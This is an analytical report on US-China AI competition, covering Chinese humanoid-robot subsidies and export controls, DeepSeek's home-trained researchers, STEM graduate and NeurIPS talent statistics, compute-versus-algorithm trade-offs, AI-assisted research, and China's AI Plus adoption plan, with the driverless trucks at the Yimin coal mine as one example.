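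The central government leaves much of the spending to provinces and cities, as it did with electric cars. Beijing's city government has set up a 15-year, 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) fund for AI and robotics. Shanghai's fund for embodied AI started with 560 million yuan. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Beijing's fund covers all of AI and Shanghai's figure is only for the first round.

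Local governments have tried to build on their existing industries. Beijing concentrates on chips and Shanghai on components, while Guangdong and Zhejiang, home to UBTech and Unitree, focus on complete humanoids. Hubei, which has a large carmaker, supports smart vehicles. If this division of labour holds, it could avoid some of the duplication seen in electric cars, but each province still has an incentive to back its own humanoid maker.

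Public money also pays for training data. In January 2025 a government-backed centre in Shanghai opened a training ground for more than 100 humanoids from different companies. Reuters reported in May 2025 that AgiBot ran about 100 robots for 17 hours a day at a site in Shanghai, where some 200 operators steered them through jobs such as folding shirts and making sandwiches. The city provided the premises for free. At 17 hours a day, 100 robots could record about half a million hours in 300 days. If all the recordings were usable, that would be nearly twice as much as Generalist AI had in November 2025.

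These centres can collect varied, well-labelled data more easily than a rental company can, and everyone can benefit if the centres share it. But a recording from one model of robot may lose much of its value when the maker changes the robot's hands or cameras. Staged kitchens and workshops also offer less variety than real ones.

The centres are also important customers. Leju, one of the five largest makers in the first half of 2026, has supplied several of them. Data production brought in 22% of the world's humanoid sales revenue in 2025, more than manufacturing's 17%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*. Some of the demand for humanoids therefore comes from governments that are trying to stimulate it. If they stopped buying before factories and shops bought enough to replace their purchases, sales could fall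 sharply.

### The warning about 150 companies and what happened next

On 27 November 2025 China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned of a possible bubble in humanoid robots. Its spokeswoman, Li Chao, said China had more than 150 humanoid robot companies, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries. She said very similar products could flood the market and leave less room for research.

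Shipments of humanoid robots nearly quadrupled in the first half of 2026, and the Spanish newspaper *El País* now counts more than 200 makers, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. The robot maker Unitree, which says it is profitable, listed its shares in Shanghai on 19 August at 150.80 yuan. Investors seem unsure what the company is worth. The shares reached 1,100 yuan on the first day, fell to about 405 by mid-October and were back at 746 on 1 December.

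Money became much harder to raise in the autumn. Investment in the sector fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June to 8.7 billion in October, according to Caixin figures in the same article. Leju suspended its planned share listing, another company withdrew its application, and AgiBot reportedly postponed its Hong Kong listing. The research firm GGII expects at least 15% of Chinese humanoid makers to fail or be taken over within three years.

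That shakeout would be mild compared with the one in electric cars. It could help the survivors, which would face less competition for engineers and public money. The planning agency's concern about research still seems justified, because a company that sells dancing robots for $4,900 has little profit to spend on developing the hands and models that factory work requires.

### Cheap bodies or better models

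China has a large advantage in robot hardware. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for a robot like Optimus would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. China still imports many of the force and torque sensors that robots need to handle fragile objects. Even so, a Chinese company can usually build and replace robots for much less than an American one, so it should win if their models are equally good.

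Many people in the industry think AI models will matter more than hardware. Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, said in August 2025 that hardware was already good enough and that developers were paying too much attention to data and too little to the design of their models. Wang sells hardware, so he had no obvious reason to play down its importance, but he did have an interest in calling his own products good enough. Tesla is struggling with its robot's hands as well as the AI, which suggests he was only partly right.

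In the optimistic scenario for the United States, a company such as Physical Intelligence, Google or Tesla develops a model that can control almost any robot. Robot bodies then become cheap, interchangeable goods, like personal computers, and most of the profit goes to whoever supplies the model. The United States could also use its larger supply of compute to train world models, simulate robots and have AI systems do some of the research.

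But America's lead in frontier models may not carry over fully to robots. The largest language models are far too big to run on a robot's own processor, and China has excellent smaller models. Nvidia used Alibaba's Qwen as the base for Cosmos-Reason1, a 2025 model that helps robots reason about physical scenes. UBTech's robots at the carmaker Zeekr used a model based on DeepSeek's R1. If Chinese robot models stayed seven months behind American ones, as Chinese language models do, a factory owner might well accept the older model to get a robot at half the price.

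Many American customers would not have that choice. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission banned imports of new foreign-made humanoids and four-legged robots. CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* reports that a White House task force had called them a cybersecurity risk to critical infrastructure. The commission's chairman said the ban applied to "new versions", according to *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots* (2026), so it may not cover models already on sale. The ban protects American makers from cheap competition, but American factories may pay more for robots and adopt them later as a result.

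Under China's own new restrictions, exporters will need licences from 29 December 2026 for some advanced legged robots, powerful joints for those robots, and related software. The Commerce Ministry says they have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). A Bloomberg report, quoted in Slashdot's *China Curbs Some Humanoid Robot Exports Over Security Concerns* (2026), says the rules cover humanoids. Stan (2026), in *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools*, explains that the hardware rules exclude most two-legged robots, while the software rules apply to robots with any number of legs.

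Chinese makers can therefore still export most humanoids without a hardware licence, and American makers can probably keep buying ordinary joints. But the software rules cover systems for collecting robot data and training models on it. China is supposed to be behind in this technology, yet Beijing is restricting its export, which suggests that Beijing also expects the models to matter as much as the hardware.

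## DeepSeek's researchers and China's supply of technical talent

Building good AI models with fewer chips takes skilled people, and China trains more scientists and engineers than any other country. The usual example is DeepSeek, which in January 2025 released R1, a model that reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* credits R1 to "a team entirely educated in China" and argues that chips are not the core of the US-China technology competition.

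*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, provides the most detailed evidence on the team. DeepSeek's first five papers list 223 people. Zegart and Johnston looked them up in OpenAlex, a free database that records which institution an author names on each publication, and used the dated records as rough career histories. Histories were available for 201 people, and 111 of those people (55%) had only ever named Chinese institutions. Another 49 had named an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year.

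In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update that added two newer papers. The list had grown to 356 authors. Of the 271 with known histories, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers in China.

### What the study does and doesn't prove

Many Chinese researchers have identical names when written in Latin letters, and Zegart and Johnston do not describe any step for telling these researchers apart. Their list of American institutions includes Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a charity for infants and toddlers, which are unlikely affiliations for DeepSeek's engineers. The record for Liang Wenfeng, the company's founder, shows him moving back and forth between China and the United States, although he studied at Zhejiang University and built his businesses in China.

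The update gives another reason for doubt. In 2025, 14 of the 31 people who had worked on every DeepSeek paper had purely Chinese records. In 2026 the group still had 31 members, who should be the same people, but only ten did. Four of them are unlikely to have taken posts abroad within a year while still working on DeepSeek's models. More likely, the database credited them with other people's papers.

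Mistakes of this kind make careers look more international than they were, so the true share of home-grown authors may be above 55%. The data also err in the other direction, because OpenAlex misses students who took a degree abroad without publishing anything. The Economist found that none of the 18 core contributors DeepSeek named for R1 held a foreign degree. That is better evidence than the count of all authors, which includes people who label data and handle legal compliance.

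So Chinese universities can train people who build a model close to the best. That doesn't mean they work independently of foreign research, since they read the same published papers as everyone else. DeepSeek is also only one company, and the founder of another, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon. A study of careers also can't show whether talent matters more than chips.

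### Counting graduates

Chinese universities and colleges expected 12.7 million graduates in 2026, according to *Newsletter Education* (2026) from ITA, Italy's trade agency. In 2020 more than 40% of Chinese graduates had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), compared with 20% of American graduates, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says China produces about eight times as many engineers and scientists each year as the United States. It appears to reason that China has four times the population, a similar rate of college attendance, and students who are twice as likely to choose STEM. Counts of degrees give much lower ratios. The most official count for doctorates is in the National Science Board's *STEM Talent* (2026), a report to the US president and Congress. ITIF's *America’s Innovation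 Future Is at Risk Without STEM Growth* (2025) uses a different count. Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues made an earlier projection for 2025 in *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth*.

| Degrees awarded in a year | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degrees in science and engineering, 2020 (ITIF) | nearly 2 million | just under 900,000 | 2.2 |
| Science and engineering doctorates, 2022 (National Science Board) | 53,400 | 44,700 | 1.2 |
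| STEM doctorates, 2022 (ITIF) | 50,970 | 33,820 | 1.5 |
| STEM doctorates, 2025 (projection by Zwetsloot and colleagues) | 77,000 | 40,000 | 1.9 |

Much of the spread comes from differences in which fields are counted. American statistics on science and engineering usually include psychology and the social sciences, and social science is the most popular of these fields among American undergraduates. A count of engineers alone would therefore favour China more than the first two rows do. The projection in the last row was probably too high. ITIF reports that the number of doctorates China awards has grown by about 9% a year since 2000, and at that rate it would have reached about 66,000 in 2025.

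Foreign students earned 39% of American science and engineering doctorates in 2023, and Zwetsloot and colleagues calculated that China would lead by more than three to one if the American total excluded foreign students. But excluding them makes sense only if they stop staying in the United States after they graduate, and most of the Chinese students do stay. The National Science Board found that 83% of those who earned American doctorates between 2017 and 2019 were still in the country in 2023, as were 85% of those who had graduated about five years earlier.

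Relative to population, the United States awards more than three times as many of these doctorates as China. The total number of researchers matters more for discovering a more efficient algorithm, because a country needs to do that only once. Installing AI in thousands of factories requires engineers at each one, so the number of engineers per factory matters more there.

The average Chinese graduate may also have learned less than the average American one, at least in the past. In *Computer Science Skills Across China, India, Russia, and the United States* (2019), Loyalka and colleagues gave the same exam to final-year computer science students in all four countries. The Americans scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher than the others, and the average American did about as well as students at elite universities in the other three. Those results are old, and Chinese universities have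 improved since. According to ITIF, seven of the ten institutions that published the most research in leading journals in the year to May 2025 were Chinese. American universities, meanwhile, more than doubled the number of bachelor's degrees they awarded in computing between 2013 and 2023.

China's workforce is already shrinking, but its supply of graduates will keep growing for some years. That growth can't continue indefinitely, because universities enrol more than ten million new students a year and only eight or nine million babies are born.

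### Where leading AI researchers work

Most graduates never work on frontier models, so some analysts count only leading AI researchers. The best-known count is by MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed. Its *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) sampled researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, and used the country of each person's first degree as a rough guide to origin. The Economist applied the same method to 600 papers, with almost 4,000 authors, from the December 2025 conference.

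| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | nearly half | half |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Chinese graduates who stayed in China | about a third | 58% | 68% |

The Economist suggests that researchers based in China could outnumber those based in America by two to one by 2028 if the trend continues. But the trend is already slowing. China's share rose by 17 percentage points in the first three years and by nine in the next three.

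NeurIPS is also becoming a worse measure of American strength. Chinese academics need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while many of the best American researchers work in companies that keep their results secret. NeurIPS accepted around 5,000 papers in 2025, so its authors include many people who are competent but not exceptional. In 2022 MacroPolo also looked at roughly the top 2% of researchers and found that the United States was still by far their most common destination.

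American AI depends heavily on people from China. About 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions earned their first degree in China, the same share as in the United States. Half of the researchers at Meta's new "superintelligence lab" in 2025 were Chinese, according to a leaked list. The proportion seems to be lower at OpenAI, where The Economist found that 15% of the 483 people who contributed to GPT-5 had a degree from China, though that group included marketing and design staff.

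### Who stays, who returns and who never leaves

If many of these people went home, China would gain talent at the United States' expense, but so far few established researchers have done so. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked down the 100 Chinese researchers at American institutions in MacroPolo's 2019 sample six years later. They found 87 still at American institutions, ten in China and three elsewhere.

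Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, was one of only ten returnees. According to Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a lower cost. A single returnee can matter a great deal if he brings together a team that China has already trained.

More researchers may return to China. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas*, which traces about 11,000 AI researchers by the year of their doctorate, finds that those who return from abroad tend to do so seven to ten years after graduating. Some of the people Sheehan and Zhuang followed had not reached that point. The Economist found that 28% of the Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned by 2025, up from 12% in 2019. The Hoover update gives a much higher figure, 70%, for DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors, as would be expected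 of people who work with a Chinese company.

Well-known researchers have continued to move to China. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at Tencent, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. In May 2026, Fowler, Dicker and Zhang described a "steady but quiet stream" of leading AI experts leaving the United States for China in *Is China winning the AI talent race?*

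China's recruitment programmes are part of the reason researchers return. The Qiming Plan offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan ($100,000), research grants and help with housing. Returnees told The Economist that they also valued interesting work and being near their families, though some complained of long hours and thought American research was still better.

The United States has meanwhile made itself less attractive. Chinese students have faced long visa delays since 2018, and in a 2021 survey 42% of Chinese researchers at American universities felt the government had racially profiled them. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners. Graduates who switched from a student visa while in the country were generally exempt, so the fee mostly affected employers hiring from abroad.

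Cuts and delays in federal research funding may do more damage. Miller and Smith, in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations*, report that 55 major research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students for autumn 2026 than a year earlier. Applications from abroad fell by 21%, while American applications rose by 3%. The universities therefore also turned away qualified Americans, mostly because they didn't know whether grants would last long enough to support them. Miller and Smith work for the universities' association, which lobbies for research funding, but the fall in admissions is hard to explain without the funding problems. China has been spending more on research and development, and in 2024 its total spending passed that of the United States for the first time, according to Cobb (2026) in *NSB Report on U.S. Science and Engineering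 Released Amid Dismissals*.

Beijing also tries to keep people from leaving. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States, and some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand in their passports. These restrictions may protect secrets, but they could discourage Chinese researchers abroad from coming home, since they might find it hard to leave again.

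People who never go abroad matter most for offsetting China's compute lag. Chinese universities supply most of the staff, while returnees add a few senior researchers.

### Can better algorithms replace chips?

Researchers can make up for missing chips by finding ways to get the same result with less computation:

effective compute = compute of the chips × efficiency of the algorithms

A country with a seventh of the chips would match its rival if its algorithms were seven times as efficient.

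DeepSeek's V2 model, released in May 2024, shows how large such gains can be. It has 236 billion parameters but uses only 21 billion of them for each token, which reduces computation. DeepSeek's researchers also reduced the memory the model needs to generate text. A chip normally stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. V2 stores these results in a compressed form that takes up 93.3% less space, so the same memory can hold them for about 15 times as much text. Compared with DeepSeek's previous large model, V2 cost 42.5% less to train and could generate text up to 5.76 times as fast. Such savings help China far more than cheap electricity does, because it is short of high-bandwidth memory.

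But DeepSeek was comparing V2 with its own earlier model, so the comparison doesn't show how efficient American models were. It also published the method, and an efficient algorithm offsets a compute lag only while American companies don't have it too. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, Chinese researchers would have to stay almost two years ahead in algorithms to cancel the sevenfold American advantage in chips. Their models are seven months behind, and nothing suggests that their algorithms are that far ahead.

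### Researchers need chips too

Finding better algorithms itself takes compute, because researchers can rarely tell in advance which ideas will work. They train many small models to compare designs, then larger ones to check that the improvements hold at scale.

Developing DeepSeek's V3 clearly took far more compute than the $6 million training run often cited as proof that talent can replace chips. That figure covers only the final run, which used 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800s, a chip designed for export to China. Zegart and Johnston cite expert estimates that the true compute cost was closer to half a billion dollars, which would make the final run little more than 1% of the total. Some of the rest may have paid for chips that DeepSeek later used for other models. Epoch AI has likewise estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments, not the final training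 of models it released.

Small experiments may also miss the most valuable ideas. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested well-known improvements one by one in small models and could explain only a small part of the past decade's efficiency gains. Much of the rest came from changes whose benefit grows with scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A lab that can run only small experiments could easily underrate such a change.

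Economists disagree about how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), examined the question using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, researchers and compute were good substitutes, so a lab short of chips could hire more researchers instead. In the second version, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, researchers and compute were each of little use without the other. The data cover too few companies and years to settle which version is right.

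Parrack's estimate that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute falls between the two. If the number of equally good researchers mattered just as much, then:

research speed = √(researchers × compute)

China has about 1.2 researchers for every American one, judging by the NeurIPS shares, and a seventh of the compute. Its research would then run at about 40% of American speed (the square root of 1.2 ÷ 7). To match American speed with that much compute, it would need seven times as many researchers as the United States. This estimate is rough because countries don't devote all their chips to research and the best researchers contribute much more than the average one.

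People who run Chinese labs seem to agree that chips hold them back. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. Their teams are among the strongest in China, and neither leader was complaining of a shortage of talent.

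The shortage of chips gives Chinese researchers a strong reason to compute more efficiently. American labs have a similar reason, though, because they can sell any chip time they save.

### Engineers who put AI to use

China's engineers could help more by speeding up the adoption of AI across the economy. For example, a factory that wants a model to predict when machines will fail needs someone to collect sensor records from machines of different makes and ages, match them to past breakdowns, and decide how certain a warning must be to justify stopping the line. Such a model needs little compute, so most of the expense is paying people who understand both the machines and the software.

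Daniel Hook, who heads the data firm Digital Science, told The Economist that China was creating a highly trained workforce familiar with AI, and that many new companies would follow. He did not estimate how much faster this would make AI spread. China also has far more factories to cover, and its engineers are spread unevenly among them.

### When AI does the research

AI now does part of this skilled work. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 90% of the code contributed at the company in September 2026, Infobae reported, citing a securities filing. Coding is only one part of research, and Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development as a whole in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but the increase is clear.

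What this does to the value of a large workforce depends on how much work is left for people. If AI did a share s of the work almost instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, then:

increase in speed = 1 ÷ (1 − s)

If AI did 26% of the work, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and people would still limit the pace because they would have to do the remaining tenth. As long as some of the work needs people, a country with more good researchers keeps an advantage, and each researcher becomes more productive. Once AI can do all of the work, Parrack's argument that chips supply labour would apply, and China's advantage in people would matter little.

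OpenAI's figures suggest that people are still necessary for AI research. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. To get more from their chips, Chinese companies most need to serve models efficiently, so engineers who are good at this should remain valuable for a while.

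That could change quickly. In the same figures, the overall success rate was 23% in March and had doubled by October. China's models are on average seven months behind, the same as the time between those two measurements. If the lag is similar for research tasks, a Chinese lab that relies on Chinese models can successfully hand over about half as many of them as a lab using the leading models.

Using AI this way also takes a lot of compute. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. That is around six times the lowest salary the Qiming Plan offers. Chinese models are much cheaper, but running them for hundreds of thousands of researchers would still take chips that China needs to serve customers. As research depends more on AI, it becomes harder for China to make up for its shortage of chips with people.

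Factory engineers will probably stay valuable for longer. An AI agent can write the software that connects a model to a production line, but someone still has to fit the sensors, watch the first trials and persuade a manager to trust the results.

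## The AI Plus plan: can the state spread AI through the economy faster?

Engineers bring AI into one workplace at a time. In August 2025 the Chinese government launched AI Plus, a plan to speed this up throughout the economy and public services. If it works, China could get more value from weaker models than the United States gets from better ones, by using them sooner and in more places.

### What the 70% and 90% targets count

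The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, chose six fields for the plan: science, industry (including farming and services), consumption, public well-being, governance and international cooperation. The document mostly suggests uses for AI, such as crop breeding, virtual teachers, help with medical diagnosis and the drafting of official paperwork. It also sets targets for "new generation smart terminal devices" and "intelligent agents" to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

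These percentages refer to the use of AI terminals and agents, not to the share of the economy that uses AI. A terminal is a device, and the plan's examples include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearables. An agent is software that carries out tasks for its user. The State Council never specified whether the 70% refers to people, households, firms or devices. By contrast, the government's 5G plan defines its 85% target for personal use as 5G phone users divided by the whole population, and it defines its target for industrial firms just as exactly.

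Local governments have adopted the targets anyway. Chongqing, a southwestern city with the rank of a province, promised in its December 2025 action plan to pass 70% in 2026, a year ahead of the national target. The Chongqing municipal government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) repeats the 90% target for 2030 but leaves the 2025 level blank, and the city has not yet built the statistical system that would measure it.

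China Electronics News (2026) describes a new national standard that may provide the missing definition, since it defines AI terminals and grades how intelligent they are. If an ordinary phone with a built-in assistant qualifies, the targets will be easy to meet. For example, if people replaced a third of their phones each year and every new phone counted, AI phones would go from none to two-thirds of all phones in two years and to nearly all of them in three, even if no firm changed how it works.

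### How orders travel from Beijing to a company

The State Council put the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, in charge of coordination and told ministries and regions to adapt the plan to their own conditions. Ministries then wrote orders for their own industries. Eight central bodies issued the order for factories, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (translated by CSET), which calls for 1,000 "benchmark enterprises" that other manufacturers can copy. In October 2026 the industry ministry added a plan for software, with a target of AI development platforms at more than 20,000 large software firms by 2028, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026).

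Provinces and cities turn these orders into lists of projects. Chongqing plans to have 200 broad applications of AI by 2030, up from 30 in 2025. The 200 include 50 "future factories", 50 schools, 30 hospitals and 15 care homes. Meeting such targets can help a local official's career. Chongqing also offers firms vouchers towards the cost of renting compute.

State-owned companies are easier to direct. The central government owns the main power, oil, telecoms and railway companies, appoints their leaders and evaluates their performance, so it can tell them to use AI.

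Private companies mostly respond to incentives. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a Stanford collection on the 15th Five-Year Plan, Charles Sun points to a Finance Ministry proposal to treat domestic products as 20% cheaper when officials compare bids. A Chinese server offered at 1.1 million yuan would count as 880,000 yuan and beat a foreign one at 1 million. Sun notes that the AI company Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the plan was final, because public contracts more or less required it.

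Companies can also try out AI at more than 30 national pilot bases, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). One under construction in Jinan, in eastern China, specialises in industrial software. The bases are supposed to turn successful trials into standards that other companies can build on.

### What the Five-Year Plan added, and who pays

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China adopted in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan. It gives AI Plus its own section and adds some practical measures, translated in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. For example, government bodies can buy computing services or lease compute, and officials should try to lower the cost of compute for small firms. Robots should go first to jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. The plan refers only briefly to exploring possible routes to artificial general intelligence,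 the stated goal of the leading American labs.

The plan also gives Beijing more say over where data centres go, after provinces built too many in the wrong places. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China points out in the DigiChina collection that the plan encourages firms and agencies to use large public clouds instead of their own small server rooms, which would make better use of scarce chips.

Neither AI Plus nor the plan's section on it has a total budget. The clearest sum is a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), which the government set up in January 2025. A separate state venture fund, launched that December with 100 billion yuan from the central government, also covers other technologies. Bank lending is far larger. Paul Triolo, also in the DigiChina collection, puts loans to small and medium-sized technology firms at 3.63 trillion yuan at the end of 2025,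 and some banks aim to increase lending to innovative companies by about 30%. But most of those borrowers are not AI companies, and they have to repay the money.

Businesses probably pay for most AI adoption themselves. The research firm IDC estimated AI-related IT spending in China at $38 billion in 2025 alone, more than four times the size of the national AI fund.

### Driverless trucks at the Yimin coal mine

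Mining is one of the uses of AI that the NDRC has said it will prioritize. In May 2025 Huaneng, a power company owned by the central government, put 100 driverless electric trucks to work at its Yimin open-pit coal mine in Inner Mongolia. The machinery maker XCMG built them, and Huawei supplied the driving software and the mine's 5G network. The trucks have no cabs, carry 90 tonnes each and can work at −40°C.

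A central computer assigns each truck to an excavator and plans its route. The truck joins the queue at the excavator, takes on a load, drives to the dump and starts again. It follows the route by satellite positioning and detects obstacles with cameras, radar and lidar. The roads move as the digging advances, so the system has to keep updating its map. When a truck meets something it can't handle, it stops, and a person in the control room looks at the video and decides what to do. When its battery runs low, it goes to a station that swaps in a full one.

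Huawei reports that the trucks do 20% more work than trucks with drivers, largely because they don't stop for shift changes and meals. At that rate, the 100 trucks do the work of 120 ordinary ones, which would need about 480 drivers if each truck running day and night needs four. The mine still needs people to supervise and repair the trucks, but it saves a lot of labor in a cold, remote place where drivers are hard to find.

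No outsider has published a test of the 20% figure, but it is not far from results elsewhere. The mining company Rio Tinto reported that in 2017 each of its driverless trucks in Australia worked about 700 hours more than a conventional truck, and that hauling costs were about 15% lower. The extra hours would be a gain of about 12% for a truck that normally works 6,000 hours a year.

Rio Tinto began testing driverless trucks in 2008 without any national plan. The trucks at the Yimin coal mine weren't a result of AI Plus either, because they started work three months before the State Council issued the plan. A 2020 order from eight central bodies telling China's coal mines to automate probably mattered more, since large state companies had both the money and the obligation to comply.

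Like drones, the trucks need few scarce chips. Many mines have similar roads, loads and machines, so a system that works at one needs only small changes at the next. Using an AI agent to handle insurance claims is harder, because the office must connect the agent to its own records, decide which mistakes it can accept and rearrange its employees' work. The agent also uses AI chips each time it processes a claim.

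### Chatbot users and firms that change how they work

In December 2025, 602 million people in China used generative AI (which produces text, pictures or video), nearly two and a half times as many as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). By June 2026 the number had passed 700 million, or just over half the population, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). Both figures come from the China Internet Network Information Center, a government body, and the second is an estimate (Wang, *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*, 2026).

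The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming ran one of the best American surveys in August 2025. Microsoft has made estimates for both countries from its own product data. The best source on American firms is the Census Bureau, which regularly asks a large sample of them whether they used AI in any part of the business in the past two weeks. Schaefer's article includes the cloud computing figures, which come from a Chinese state think tank.

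| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People who use generative AI | over 50% of the population (June 2026) | 55% of adults aged 18 to 64 (August 2025) |
| Working-age people who use AI, by Microsoft's estimate (late 2025) | 16% | 28% |
| Firms that use AI | over 30% of larger manufacturers (June 2026) | about 18% of all firms (early 2026) |
| Use of cloud computing | about 28% | about 60% |

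The surveys and Microsoft's estimates conflict on how widely individuals use AI in the two countries. The Chinese survey counts children and the elderly, so the share of working-age adults who use AI must be well above half and may be higher than in the United States. Microsoft's figure for China is probably too low because the company sees little of what people do in Chinese apps. Individual use is probably similar in the two countries, and neither has a lead large enough to offset a sevenfold gap in compute.

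Most of this use is casual. People's Daily's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026) reports that 76% of Chinese users ask AI questions, while 32.5% use it for work summaries, meeting notes or presentations. That 32.5% is about 230 million people, or at most a little under a third of China's workforce, since some may be students. In the American survey, 37% used generative AI for work. Gallup found at the end of 2025 that only 12% of American employees used AI at work every day.

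The figures for firms are even harder to compare. China's 30% covers only manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million), while the American 18% includes small shops and restaurants. Larger firms use AI more in both countries, so the Chinese lead in the table may come entirely from firm size. IDC found that more than 60% of leading Chinese companies had begun to use generative AI in core work such as research and customer service, but that figure could include companies running only small trials.

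The NDRC's own figure is far higher. It told reporters in late 2026 that AI had reached an overall penetration rate of more than 80% in China's key industries. Unless those industries are far ahead of the rest, the figure is unlikely to mean that 80% of firms use AI, since fewer than 40% of larger manufacturers did in June. The NDRC may be counting an industry, or a stage of production, as having adopted AI once some companies in it use the technology.

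Even an accurate count of firms would leave out how much each one does with AI. A rough measure needs both:

share of work that uses AI = share of firms with AI × share of their work that uses it

If 80% of firms used AI for 2% of their work, it would be used for 1.6% of all work. If only 20% of firms used it, but for 30% of their work, that share would be 6%. Neither government publishes the share of work that firms use AI for, which matters more for productivity than the share of firms using it.

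### Ding's argument that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has the best-known theory of why spreading AI through the economy matters. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which are useful in many industries and keep improving. In Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022), he argues that countries gained economic power more by adopting these technologies widely than by inventing them first or dominating one new industry.

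His main example is the late 19th century. Britain, France and Germany were stronger than the United States in science and made sophisticated machine tools. But American firms used machine tools across many more industries to make standardised, interchangeable parts, and the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to ordinary engineers. New American public universities and technical institutes trained large numbers of them, while Britain trained too few. Germany trained plenty but taught them mostly theory, with weak links to industry.

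In his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding adds the example of Japan. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. But outside the electronics industry, American firms used computers more widely than Japanese firms did, helped by a larger supply of software engineers.

If Ding is right, a seven-month lead in AI models matters little by itself. He expects a general-purpose technology to take about four decades to have its full effect, so a country that uses AI in more industries has plenty of time to overtake the one that invents it. This argument is the best theoretical support for AI Plus, but Ding doubts that China will benefit, because he thinks it is better at inventing technologies than at spreading them.

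He calls this China's "diffusion deficit". In a 2023 article, he sorted the measures in an international innovation index into two groups. China's average rank was about 14th in the world on measures of its ability to innovate and about 47th on measures of its ability to spread innovations. In his book, he also counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, as a rough guide to where students could get decent training in AI. The United States had 159 and China had 29.

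Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, sees the same weakness. He writes in the DigiChina collection that far more of China's research breakthroughs happen in state universities and institutes than in companies, and that the two groups are poorly connected. That resembles Ding's account of 19th-century Germany. China's low use of the cloud is another sign of this weakness, because renting AI through the cloud is the easiest way for a small firm to start using it.

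Huang Ping, who studies innovation at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, holds almost the opposite view. In an essay translated in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, he argues that China is weak at going from "0 to 1" (making original breakthroughs) but strong at going from "1 to 10" (improving a technology and selling it at scale). His examples include mobile payments, high-speed rail and electric cars. He wants the government to spend less on basic research and to create demand for AI by having its own departments and companies buy it.

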